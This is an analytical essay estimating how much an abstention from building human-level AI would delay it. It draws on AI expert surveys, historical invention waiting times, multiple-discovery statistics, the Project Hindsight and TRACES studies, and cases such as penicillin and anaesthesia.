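Wording is a bigger problem, and not only in questions about tasks and occupations. In 2023 half the respondents named the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of human-level AI by particular years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The organisers give both versions equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. They also have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves,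 which takes several judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

Some answers from 2016 contradict each other. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task, which would include AI research. But the median estimates for automating the job of an AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had gone to university. Respondents who had studied in Asia even expected the AI researcher's job to be automated about five years later than human jobs in general.

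Experts' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and found that the combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The combined date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after the release of ChatGPT.

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set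 of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd reports that in another AI Impacts survey, of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI's solution came 28 years earlier. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) did better on a slightly easier question, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

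A few forecasts erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, and later put the figure at about 75%.

Errors of this size matter less for the gap than for dates, because the gap is a difference between two dates. Someone who puts both feasibility and arrival 20 years too late still gets the gap right. But the two errors have to match closely. Suppose that each date has a typical error of σ years and that the errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the difference is then

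σ · √(2 · (1 − ρ))

If two estimated dates each have a standard deviation of 20 years and are uncorrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 28 years. With a correlation of 0.9, it is still about 9 years, which is as long as many guesses at the gap between feasibility and arrival. Subtracting one survey's date from another's therefore can't reliably estimate that gap, since different people answered differently worded questions.

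### The question to ask

It would be better to ask each respondent directly how long the delay would be. Katja Grace guessed in 2014 that the extra delay would be short, and she later led the AI Impacts surveys, but those surveys did not include that question.

The question would have to state that work on narrow AI continues, since otherwise people will imagine a halt to all AI research. It would also need to settle whether a large collection of narrow products counts as human-level AI. And the abstention should start on the feasibility date, because if it started today it might delay feasibility too, and the answer would mix two effects. AI Impacts' definition of a feasible task can serve for the starting point:

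*Suppose that one of the best-resourced laboratories could now build, within a year, a single system that does nearly every cognitive task about as well as people can. No organisation tries to. The same people and money go into improving AI products for particular tasks. After how many years would there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such a system exists anyway?*

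## How long past inventions waited after they became possible

AI researchers can only guess how long human-level AI would take to appear unplanned, but thousands of other inventions already exist. If we know when somebody could first have made one of them, we can calculate the delay by subtracting that date from the date when somebody did.

In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok asked which ideas people could have had much earlier but didn't. A student of Aristotle could have proposed testing treatments on randomly chosen patients. The "bullet time" effect in the 1999 film *The Matrix* needed only several cameras that fired at the same moment. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) suggests a philosophical example, Gettier cases, in which somebody has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. They seem to rely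 on nothing philosophers learned in the last two millennia, which would make them about 2,300 years late.

Tabarrok suspected that ideas for inventions that have long been possible are unusually hard to find, because anyone who has one must wonder why nobody had it before. But we can't judge how common long waits are from a few striking examples.

### When 166 inventions became possible

Brian Potter, of the newsletter *Construction Physics*, tried a larger sample in *How long do we wait for new inventions?* (2026). He gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 a list of 190 major inventions and asked how much earlier people could have built each one. The list seems to be the one he used in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), which covers the inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions.

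For each invention, Claude gave the earliest date somebody could plausibly have built it and the earliest date building it would have been straightforward. A working example counted even if it would have been useless. Of the 166 inventions that received dates, 64% came within 50 years of the first date and 90% within 50 years of the second.

The waiting-time model can turn these percentages into rough averages. If an invention arrives at a constant rate of r a year once it is feasible, the chance that it arrives within 50 years is 1 − e^(−50r). A chance of 0.64 gives r = 0.020, and a chance of 0.90 gives r = 0.046.

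| Clock starts at | Came within 50 years | Implied mean wait | Implied median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date | 64% | 49 years | 34 years |
| Earliest straightforward date | 90% | 22 years | 15 years |

The inventions surely didn't all have the same rate. A mixture of easy and hard inventions produces many short waits and a few very long ones, so the real medians were probably shorter than these estimates.

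The mean wait is less than half as long when counted from the straightforward date instead of the earliest plausible date. The earliest plausible date is close to hindsight feasibility, since somebody who knew the design could have found the materials. The straightforward date is probably closer to contemporary feasibility, because building something is rarely straightforward until the knowledge behind it has spread. The shorter waits are therefore the better guide for deciding whether to start a project.

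When Potter's results came out, Tabarrok revisited the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) and concluded that people invent most useful technologies quite quickly once they can. That is fair if the wait is counted from the straightforward date, but about 60 of the 166 inventions came more than half a century after the plausible date.

### Flight and anaesthesia

An aeroplane needs an engine that is powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so Marginal Revolution puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later.

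In the late 1880s, people lacked not only the engine but also the knowledge of how to steer an aircraft and shape its wings. The Wrights worked on these problems from 1899 to 1902 with kites, gliders and a wind tunnel before they fitted an engine. Other people tried to fly throughout those 15 years. Samuel Langley had money from the US government, and his machine crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights succeeded. The 15-year gap is therefore for a goal that many people were openly pursuing.

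General anaesthesia took far longer, arriving three centuries after it became possible, though every surgical patient would have wanted it. Tabarrok lists it with the stethoscope and reinforced concrete among the most overdue inventions. The German botanist Valerius Cordus described how to make ether in 1540. In 1842 a country doctor in Georgia used it in an operation but didn't publish, and in 1846 the Boston dentist William Morton demonstrated the method in public.

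Doctors seem to have lacked a hint that ether could block pain. By the 1830s young Americans were inhaling it at parties, and the Georgia doctor noticed that they bruised themselves without feeling it. Anaesthesia was about 300 years late by hindsight feasibility, but if doctors needed that hint, it may have been only a decade or two late by contemporary feasibility.

Anaesthesia is a better parallel than flight for human-level AI that nobody is trying to build, because people already had its ingredients and were using them for other things. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, is a more recent case. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the historian Joan Bromberg, who notes that the maser's scientific and technical predecessors existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. If human-level AI needs a similar combination of things that narrow AI already supplies,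 the wait for it could also be long.

### How to show that an invention could have come earlier

Claims that an invention came late often fail under close examination. Jason Crawford, who has collected many of them, proposes a standard of proof in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on the blog *The Roots of Progress*. Under this standard, anyone who says that people could have built something much earlier has to rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the obstacle.

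Crawford learned this from the bicycle. Its ancestor, a two-wheeler that riders pushed along with their feet, seemed to be made of wood and iron, both ancient materials. Then a reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction. Similarly, Hero of Alexandria described a ball that spun when steam escaped from it, and people sometimes say this means the Romans had a steam engine, but by one analysis James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque.

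It can be easier to show that an invention was impossible before a certain date than to show when it became possible. Crawford is confident that nobody could have built a practical computer before the amplifying vacuum tube of 1907. Several teams had built computers with mechanical relays, but these were slow, and the military badly wanted faster ones. The ENIAC, completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes and was roughly a thousand times faster. But Crawford can't say whether the 38-year delay after 1907 was due to unreliable tubes or the lack of a key insight. Similarly, estimates of the hardware that human-level AI needs may rule out early dates, but they can't establish when it became possible.

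Crawford's standard also differs from Potter's rule about useless examples. Crawford requires an invention to be powerful, reliable and cheap enough for real use, and The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* measures the wait only from when the invention is technically possible and somebody would pay for it. Potter's rule can start the wait sooner, which makes it longer. A human-level AI that cost a million dollars an hour to run would be feasible by Potter's rule, but by Crawford's standard the wait would not have begun.

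Even after an invention becomes possible, inventors have to get the idea, free themselves from other work, find money and discard failed attempts. Crawford therefore considers it normal for a recent invention to wait many years, for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century to have waited several decades, and for an earlier one to have waited centuries. More than 50 years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's, more than ten years between the discovery of penicillin and a usable drug, and several years between the first popular smartphones and ride-hailing apps such as Uber.

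Crawford explains the trend by the amount of research in the world, the speed at which researchers communicate, the size of the market and the strength of taboos. The first three favour a short wait for AI. A reader objected that social conditions can account for any delay, which makes the explanation hard to test. This is a serious problem, especially since Crawford could think of no wait that the model failed to explain. The model is still useful for judging whether these conditions would lengthen or shorten the wait, but it can't be used to estimate the wait in years.

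### The wait for a second inventor

We can estimate how long inventions waited without knowing when they became feasible. Suppose an invention is feasible from time 0 and independent inventors succeed at a constant combined rate of r per year. The mean wait for the first success is then 1/r years, as in the waiting-time model.

Suppose the first success comes at time T, and the other inventors don't hear of it and carry on. Since the rate is constant, their chance of success in the following year is the same as in any earlier year. The chance that no second success has come by time T + s is e^(−rs), and the mean time from the first success to the second is again 1/r.

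The average wait from feasibility to the first success is therefore the same as the average wait from the first success to the second, which we can sometimes observe. If second inventors typically succeed ten years after the first, the first probably succeeded about ten years after the invention became possible.

*busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) applies the same model to mathematical proofs and states its assumptions. The model assumes that a theorem does not get easier to prove over time, and that the number of people who have already proved it does not affect those who haven't.

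The second assumption can't be exactly right, because the first inventor to succeed is no longer trying. With n equally good inventors, the wait between the first and second successes is on average n/(n − 1) times as long as the wait for the first. That is twice as long with two inventors, but only about 5% longer with 20.

The assumption that nothing gets easier matters more. The illustrative rate for narrow AI starts at 0.1 a year and grows by about 65% a year, which makes the median wait for the first success 3 years. By then the rate has risen to 0.45, so the median wait for the second success is only 1.1 years. Using the second wait to estimate the first would give a figure that is far too low.

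Anaesthesia looks like an extreme case of this. If successes had come at a constant rate, with a mean wait of 300 years, the chance of a second within four years of the first would have been about 1.3%. Either Morton's timing was a coincidence or the rate had risen steeply by the 1840s.

Single cases can't settle much. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew an aeroplane in Paris in 1906, when many Europeans still doubted the Wrights' reports. Counting his flight as an independent success, which is generous, gives an interval of three years between the Wrights' first flight and his. But a single three-year interval is compatible with a mean anywhere between 1 and 58 years, using the usual 90% range. The 15 years from feasible engine to flight is well within that range.

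### How often a second inventor turns up

Sociologists have collected cases of independent multiple discovery for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in 1922, including the calculus, the telephone and natural selection. Robert Merton found 261 in 1961 and pointed out that multiple discovery had itself been discovered repeatedly. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Merton even suggested that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, which would make discoveries made only once the exceptions that need explaining.

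But long lists of doubles don't show how often doubles happen. That requires starting from a list of discoveries and counting the doubles among them, as Potter's 2025 essay did for the 190 historic inventions. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable version or made a serious attempt, and for 72, more than one person had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries.

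Ordinary research is independently duplicated far less often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of American academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects are beaten before they are finished. A study of protein structures, a field in which teams register their finished work before publication, found 2.9%. Among US patents, the share was about 0.02%, judging by formal disputes over who invented something first.

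Clancy used these figures to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished. If an abandoned idea has a 2% to 3% chance each year of occurring to somebody else, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will publish it in the next 20 years, and the mean wait is 33 to 50 years. For an important idea, Clancy tried 10% a year, which gives only a 12% chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years and a mean wait of 10 years. The 10% is an illustration, but important problems do attract more people. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one.

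People already agree that human-level AI would be valuable, so it should have a short wait, but the step that makes it possible may have a longer one. Clancy thinks that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance is clear only afterwards, because few people work on them and nobody may replace a researcher who gives up. In a world of narrow AI, an unprofitable step towards general AI could easily be one of these. Potter found many doubles on a list that includes inventions people valued only later, but he considers this weak evidence that those inventions had doubles too, because he didn't count them separately.

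### News of the first success

Most rivals give up or start copying once they hear that somebody has succeeded. Patents and scientific credit go to the first, so sensible people check what exists before they begin. This cuts short the record of independent inventions, which can include a second success only if it happened before the second inventor heard of the first.

Suppose that the news takes d years to reach the other inventors. The intervals that make it into the record then have a mean of

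1/r − d / (e^(rd) − 1)

The table shows what happens if d is two years.

| True mean wait | Inventions with a recorded second success | Mean recorded interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 63% | 0.8 years |
| 10 years | 18% | 1.0 years |
| 50 years | 4% | 1.0 years |

The recorded interval between two independent inventions of the same thing stays near one year whether the true wait is 2 years or 50. A historian who averaged these intervals across a list of famous cases would mostly be measuring how fast news travelled, and would conclude that inventions come almost as soon as they are possible.

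The share of inventions with a second success is more informative. If that share is f, then r = −ln(1 − f)/d. Potter's 72 cases out of 190 make f about 38%, which implies a mean wait of 2.1 times d. If rivals typically kept working for five years without knowing of the first success, the mean wait was about 10 years. If they did so for ten years, it was about 21, close to the 22 years implied by Claude's straightforward dates. This match may be luck, since nobody has measured d, and some of the 72 near-successes came well before the official inventor's success. Still, the estimates suggest that waits for major inventions were on the order of one or two decades.

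In Potter's data, the share of inventions with more than one inventor changed little between 1800 and 1970. This is consistent with Crawford's view that waits have become shorter, because the share depends on r multiplied by d. If inventors became twice as fast and news travelled in half the time, the share would stay the same.

Occasionally, news of a discovery doesn't spread at all. The physicist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again. Clancy describes two larger cases. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the topics of papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. After it ended, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had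 stumped him for 20 years. Able, well-funded mathematicians can therefore go decades without finding results that were within their reach, although Clancy notes that the most important results may have crossed the border or been found independently on both sides.

### Inventions that nobody has made

Potter's list contains only inventions that exist, so it omits anything that became possible in 1850 but that nobody has yet thought of. The wait for such an invention is already longer than most of those on the list. Statisticians call this missing information about unfinished waits *censoring*.

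A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 100 inventions became feasible in 1800, half with a mean wait of 20 years and half with a mean wait of 500 years. By 1970, people would have made nearly all of the first half but only about 14 of the second. A historian who studied only the 64 that existed would find that 79% were made within 50 years of becoming feasible, compared with 51% of all 100.

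Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has properly identified because we know who succeeded but usually not how many people worked on the same problem and failed. If funders pay fewer and fewer teams to work on a problem, its solution may become "anything but inevitable", at least for some time. That is close to what would happen if every company stopped working on general AI.

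The psychologist Dean Simonton tried to estimate the number of missing discoveries from the pattern of the others. If each potential discovery has μ independent discoverers on average, and they succeed by chance, the share with exactly k discoverers follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

The ratio of triples to doubles is then μ/3. If there were a third as many triples as doubles, μ would be 1, and the share of discoveries that nobody makes would be e^(−1), or 37%, under the formula.

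According to Simonton's summary in *Abstracts 1-199*, this distribution accounted for almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. It also implied a large proportion of total failures, so Simonton concluded in 1978 that scientific and technical progress is largely not predetermined. A second study, of 579 multiple discoveries, also supported chance over individual genius and the spirit of the age as the explanation.

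The good fit doesn't make the estimated number of failures reliable. Nobody can observe the discoveries that no one made, so the estimate depends entirely on the formula holding for them too. If news of a success leads others to stop working on the same problem, or if some discoveries are much easier than the rest, similar numbers of doubles and triples could occur with a very different number of failures.

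### From past inventions to AI

Censoring makes the historical waits look too short, but other errors could go either way. Claude had the date of each invention and was trained on histories that usually describe what came just before it. It might therefore have treated the last new ingredient as essential and dated feasibility too late. It might also have overlooked a small part, such as a ball bearing, and dated feasibility too early. Claude alone dated all 166 inventions, so the same mistake could affect most of them. Potter published the prompt and output for each invention, so a historian of technology could recheck a random 20 by Crawford's standard.

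Hindsight probably makes the estimated waits too long. Someone who knows the design of a working aeroplane can trace its parts back to the 1880s, but an engineer of the time had to choose among many designs, most of which would have crashed. Using the straightforward date presumably reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a design also seems more straightforward to someone who has seen it work.

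AI research is also much larger and better connected than research was in the nineteenth century. If Crawford is right about what shortens waits, 22 years is too long a wait to expect for a modern technology that many companies are trying to build. An agreement not to build human-level AI would act like one of the taboos he describes, such as the one that made inventing birth control controversial in the twentieth century. Researchers would still have money and fast communication, but would use them for other goals.

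The largest difficulty is that most of the inventors on Potter's list were looking for what they found. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a reaping machine between 1786 and 1831, and although nobody organised these attempts, everyone involved wanted a machine that cut grain. The waits for such inventions are better evidence of how long human-level AI would take if many small teams were trying to build it than of how long it would take to emerge from improvements to translation software and self-driving cars. Accidental discoveries are the closer parallel, and Potter's published outputs would be a good starting point for studying them. A researcher could mark whether anyone was looking for each of the 166 inventions, then compare the waits of the two groups.

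## Whether directed research arrives sooner than undirected research

In the 1960s two US government agencies studied whether useful technology comes mainly from people who are looking for it. The Department of Defense traced its weapons back to the research behind them and gave most of the credit to work with a set purpose. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded by studying civilian inventions, and it credited mostly research with no practical aim.

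### Project Hindsight

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covered 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers looked in each system for new knowledge that its predecessor had not used, then interviewed people until they found whoever first had the idea. They counted each new idea, together with the first demonstration that it could work, as one "event". They documented 710 events and thought a longer search would have found two to three times as many.

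Technology accounted for 91% of the events and science for 9%. Work on a particular weapon or other system produced 61% of the events, and work on a general military need, such as better transistors, another 27%. In a separate summary of the project, Sherwin, the defence official who oversaw it, put the share of undirected science at 0.3%.

Science done to solve an assigned problem was used in a weapon after a median of nine years, while some undirected science took 20 years or more. The 11-year difference may be a poor estimate of the extra delay, because the longer figure seems to rest on only about two events (0.3% of 710). The teams also looked mainly at work done since 1945, so they would have missed most science that took 30 years.

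Hindsight's spending figures are more useful. Between 1945 and 1963 the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research, and industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. The department paid directly for 85% of the advances that Hindsight found in weapons, and defence contractors paid for another 9%. Per dollar, military research therefore produced about three times as many of these advances as other research did, or about nine times as many if the contractors' advances count as military.

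This gives a rough estimate of how much work on other things equals a year of direct work, which Davidson's model left open. The illustrative rates of 0.1 and 0.5 a year assume a ratio of five, which is within the range. The true ratio could be lower, because civilian researchers may have avoided problems that the military was already paying others to solve. The investigators also worked for the department and may have found its own projects easier to trace. But the shares seem repeatable, because two teams that separately studied the same torpedo arrived at nearly the same ones.

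For most of the systems, the teams found 100 to 150 new contributions, and a single contribution almost never explained much of the improvement. A weapon could have emerged unplanned only if people had made all of these contributions for other reasons and somebody had then combined them. But the contributions were easy to reuse, and more than 80% of them were also used in other weapons.

Deliberate projects also started before all the pieces existed. The developers of the Lance missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft began after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was available. For the Minuteman II missile, 60% of the events came after development had started. A deliberate project can make the missing pieces as it goes, whereas a technology that comes about by accident can arrive only after other people have made them all.

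*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson 1967) compared new weapons with similar ones from 10 to 20 years earlier. Only 10% of the innovations behind the improvement existed when engineers designed the older weapons, so the new ones could hardly have been built with the technology available then. This suggests that a technology arrives fairly soon after it becomes feasible if a rich organisation is actively trying to get it.

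### TRACES

The National Science Foundation's study *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES, came out in 1968. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* describes it as a response to Hindsight. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago carried out the study, which covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen solid).

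| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Events | 710 | 341 |
| Look-back | Mostly to 1945 | To the 1850s |
| Share from research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |
| Time from that research to use | 20 years or more in some cases | Most often 20 to 30 years |

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study went. In TRACES, about 239 events came from research with no practical aim, and about 90% of these occurred more than ten years before the innovation, leaving about 24 in the decade before it. Most of the other 102 events, which came from research with a practical mission or from development, seem to have fallen in that decade. If TRACES had covered only those ten years, research with no practical aim would have accounted for between a fifth and a third of the events, instead of 70%.

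A fifth is still far more than 0.3%, so other differences must matter too. Two of the five innovations in TRACES, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientists and would naturally draw on science. The studies also sorted research differently, so the first demonstration of a new concept could count as technology in one and science in the other. And each event counted equally, so the invention of the transistor had the same weight as a better way to weld aluminium.

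Hindsight's decision to look back only about 20 years was defensible, because the events it found became rarer more than five years before a weapon's development began. Some of that decline may have come from people forgetting old work and losing the records. Sherwin accepted that undirected science mattered over 50 years or more, but he thought it reached engineers mostly as established theory, through textbooks and university courses.

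Neither study makes quite the right comparison for human-level AI. Research on translation software is directed too, but at a different goal. The studies would need to compare work aimed at a goal with work aimed at something else that turns out to help. Hindsight found some examples of the latter, such as a method for melting titanium and uranium that steelmakers adopted, but too few to calculate a share.

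The two studies' findings do agree about the last stage. In TRACES, it took an average of about nine years to get from conceiving an innovation to demonstrating it, and most of the work in those years had a practical goal. People without such a goal had supplied many of the ingredients but rarely combined them.

### When money starts to help

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell that human-level AI was a "Manhattan Project" away. They define a problem's *surface area* as how far people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. If the surface area is small, progress depends on a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each building on the last, so hiring thousands more researchers achieves little. As the theory improves, the problem breaks up into separate tasks that money can speed up. They use *runway* for the stage at which a huge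 project could finish the job within several years.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and the first atomic bomb test followed in July 1945, six years and seven months later. Levin and Maas consider the route to a bomb clear by 1942 and count 3.5 years for the sprint that followed, which leaves about three years for working out the method. They argue that a sprint started ten years earlier would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, even with 40% of US national income, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

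The atomic bomb's history doesn't divide neatly into undirected and directed research. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that their planned design would not work with plutonium and had to develop a much harder one. Some research was already directed in the three years before the Manhattan Project, when physicists in several countries were working on a bomb. Hahn and Strassmann, however, discovered fission by accident while looking for new heavy elements.

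Apollo started much further along. By May 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, engineers had understood the principles of rocket flight for decades and had been launching satellites since 1957. NASA chose its method, a small lander that separates from a mother ship in lunar orbit, in July 1962, and the landing came seven years later. Almost all of Apollo's eight years went into building and testing.

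The Polaris missile was developed even faster. Its engineers settled the main technical questions only in April 1957, and a submarine carrying the missile was at sea in June 1960. In hindsight, the missile used surprisingly little new technology, partly because the schedule left no time for long research. A crash programme can therefore be quick because its managers choose a design that avoids unsolved problems, which may not be possible for human-level AI.

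Levin and Maas list several signs that a field has reached the runway:

- Researchers can name the problems that remain, and solving them all would finish the job.
- They can predict how much performance will improve with more computing, data or other things that money buys.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent.
- There are several approaches to each obstacle, and teams can try them at the same time.
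- Tests give quick results.
- Companies and governments behave as if success were close, for example by suddenly raising far more money.

In 2020 they thought AI had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. By comparison, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US national income at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. Leading AI companies now spend far more than a few billion, so that reason no longer holds.

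They also describe a case with no runway, in which human-level AI needs one last discovery, perhaps from mathematics or neuroscience, that costs almost nothing to apply to existing systems. A massive project would then save little time. The extra delay from relying on narrow AI would depend on whether the people improving it were likely to make that discovery, or to notice it if someone else did.

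Levin and Maas think it would be surprising if human-level AI didn't take large-scale engineering, because the closest precedents all did. Besides the bomb and Apollo, they name the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and a detector for gravitational waves. But they list only large engineering projects, so the list is little evidence that large-scale engineering is needed. Anaesthesia would have been a precedent for doing without it, since its ingredients were old and cheap.

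### The crash programmes that failed

Famous crash programmes are a biased sample, because the failures don't become famous. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing something like human-level AI, and started far too early. From 1946 to 1961 the US government spent about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft, and none flew on nuclear power. Project Hindsight has the same bias, because its teams traced only systems that succeeded.

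Some failed projects help other projects. The Navaho missile never entered service, but the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found it was one of the most productive sources of technology for other weapons. Its engineers had very specific goals that they could not reach with existing guidance systems or engines, and they were free to try several solutions to each problem.

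The average deliberate project must take longer than the three to eight years that the Manhattan Project and Apollo alone would suggest, because some projects start too early and others never succeed. Levin and Maas imagine a future in which governments attempt ten sprints towards human-level AI and nine are premature. Judging by the famous successes therefore makes deliberate projects look too fast, which exaggerates the extra delay from waiting for human-level AI to arrive by accident.

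### Accidents

Penicillin was discovered by accident but became a drug through a deliberate project. In September 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that mould had killed bacteria in a dish in his London laboratory. He published the finding the next year but couldn't purify the substance, and few people took it further. In 1939 Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying penicillin systematically at Oxford. They cured infected mice in May 1940 and treated their first patient in February 1941. He improved, but died after the supply ran out. American government laboratories and drug companies worked out how to grow the mould in large tanks, and by the Normandy landings of June 1944 they were making enough for the Allied wounded.

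Penicillin took nearly 16 years to go from Fleming's dish to mass production. There was no organised project for about the first 11 years, and the remaining five were spent on one. The lack of a project probably caused less than 11 years of delay, because Chain relied on freeze-drying, which was still quite new in 1939. A project that began in 1929 might have needed more than five years.

Human-level AI might also start out as something weak and unstable that nobody develops. A general ability in a commercial product would probably attract attention sooner than Fleming's mould did, since companies constantly test their products and customers report what the products can do. But somebody would still have to decide to develop it.

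*Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) examined 1,437 drugs on the market and found that accidents played a part in the discovery of 84 of them, or 5.8%. Of these, 31 involved a laboratory incident and 53 came from something doctors noticed in patients. Another 263 drugs were chemical relatives of those 84, so 24% of the drugs go back to an accident.

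A share like this can be converted into a ratio of rates. Suppose accidents and deliberate searches go on side by side, at constant rates of a and d per year. Accidents then produce a share f of the discoveries, where

f = a / (a + d), so d / a = (1 − f) / f

Deliberate search is about 16 times as fast as accident if 5.8% of discoveries are accidental, and about three times as fast if 24% are. The 5.8% figure is better for original discoveries, because the 24% includes related drugs, which chemists usually made on purpose.

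Even a factor of 16 may overstate how often drugs would be discovered by accident if nobody were searching for them. Most of the accidents happened to doctors and chemists who knew what a useful drug looked like, in an industry that could test and sell one. A world without any search for drugs would have fewer such people. But the estimate also errs in the other direction, since people who stopped searching for drugs would do other work, and some of that work would lead to accidental discoveries too.

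### Technologies that people left alone

Sometimes a technology is feasible and apparently valuable, and nobody builds it. In a 2022 report for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger examined why people have rejected geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The best-known proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and lowered global temperatures by about half a degree for a year or two. Estimates typically put the cost at a few billion dollars a year, which is small compared with the damage from climate change, although the side effects could be serious. Thirty-five years after the eruption, no government has tried it on a scale large enough to affect the climate.

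People have nevertheless cooled the planet by accident. Sulphur from ships and power stations forms particles that reflect sunlight, which has offset part of the warming for decades. People who refuse to do something on purpose can still cause it as a by-product of an activity they are paid for, if the by-product takes no extra effort.

Crewed Moon landings have been feasible for more than half a century, but industry work on closely related problems has not produced another one as a by-product. The last crew to land there left in December 1972. Since then, rocket companies have made it far cheaper to launch satellites, but none of them has landed people on the Moon, because satellite customers don't need it.

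Human cloning is an intermediate case. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and in 2013 a team in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. Medical research with a narrower purpose supplied much of the method for human cloning, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. There is little demand, and the remaining step is easy to recognise and widely condemned. If Katja Grace is right that there is no sharp line between narrow and general AI, stopping just short of human-level AI would be harder.

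### From these ratios to years

Hindsight's spending figures suggest that direct work is worth 3 to 9 times as much as work on other things, and the drug study suggests 3 to 16 times. With the illustrative rate of 0.5 a year for a deliberate project, these ratios give the following extra delays, measured as differences in median wait.

| Direct work is worth | Extra delay if rates stay constant | Extra delay if both rates grow by 65% a year |
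|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 3 years | 1 year |
| 9 times as much | 11 years | 3 years |
| 16 times as much | 21 years | 4 years |

Growth in the rates matters about as much as the ratio between them. The rate of 0.5 is also a guess, and is optimistic if most deliberate projects start too early. If a project took five years on average instead of two, all the delays in the constant-rate column would be two and a half times as long.

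The ratios come from weapons and drugs, fields where someone was willing to pay for the intermediate steps. If human-level AI requires a step that no customer wants, the extra delay could be far longer than any in the table.

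## What old AI problems show when rerun with new methods

Programmers can test whether the hardware needed for an AI milestone existed before the milestone was reached. They take a milestone with a known date, solve the same problem with a method invented later, and find the slowest computer on which that method still succeeds. If such computers were on sale years before the milestone, the hardware was ready at least that much earlier. The gap could be larger, because an even better method might work on an even older machine.

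*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test, run on real old hardware by the computer scientists Fichte, Hecher and Szeider. They tested programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. They ran programs from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems. With the right software, a computer from 1999 could therefore have roughly matched what the programs of its time could do on machines built twenty years later.

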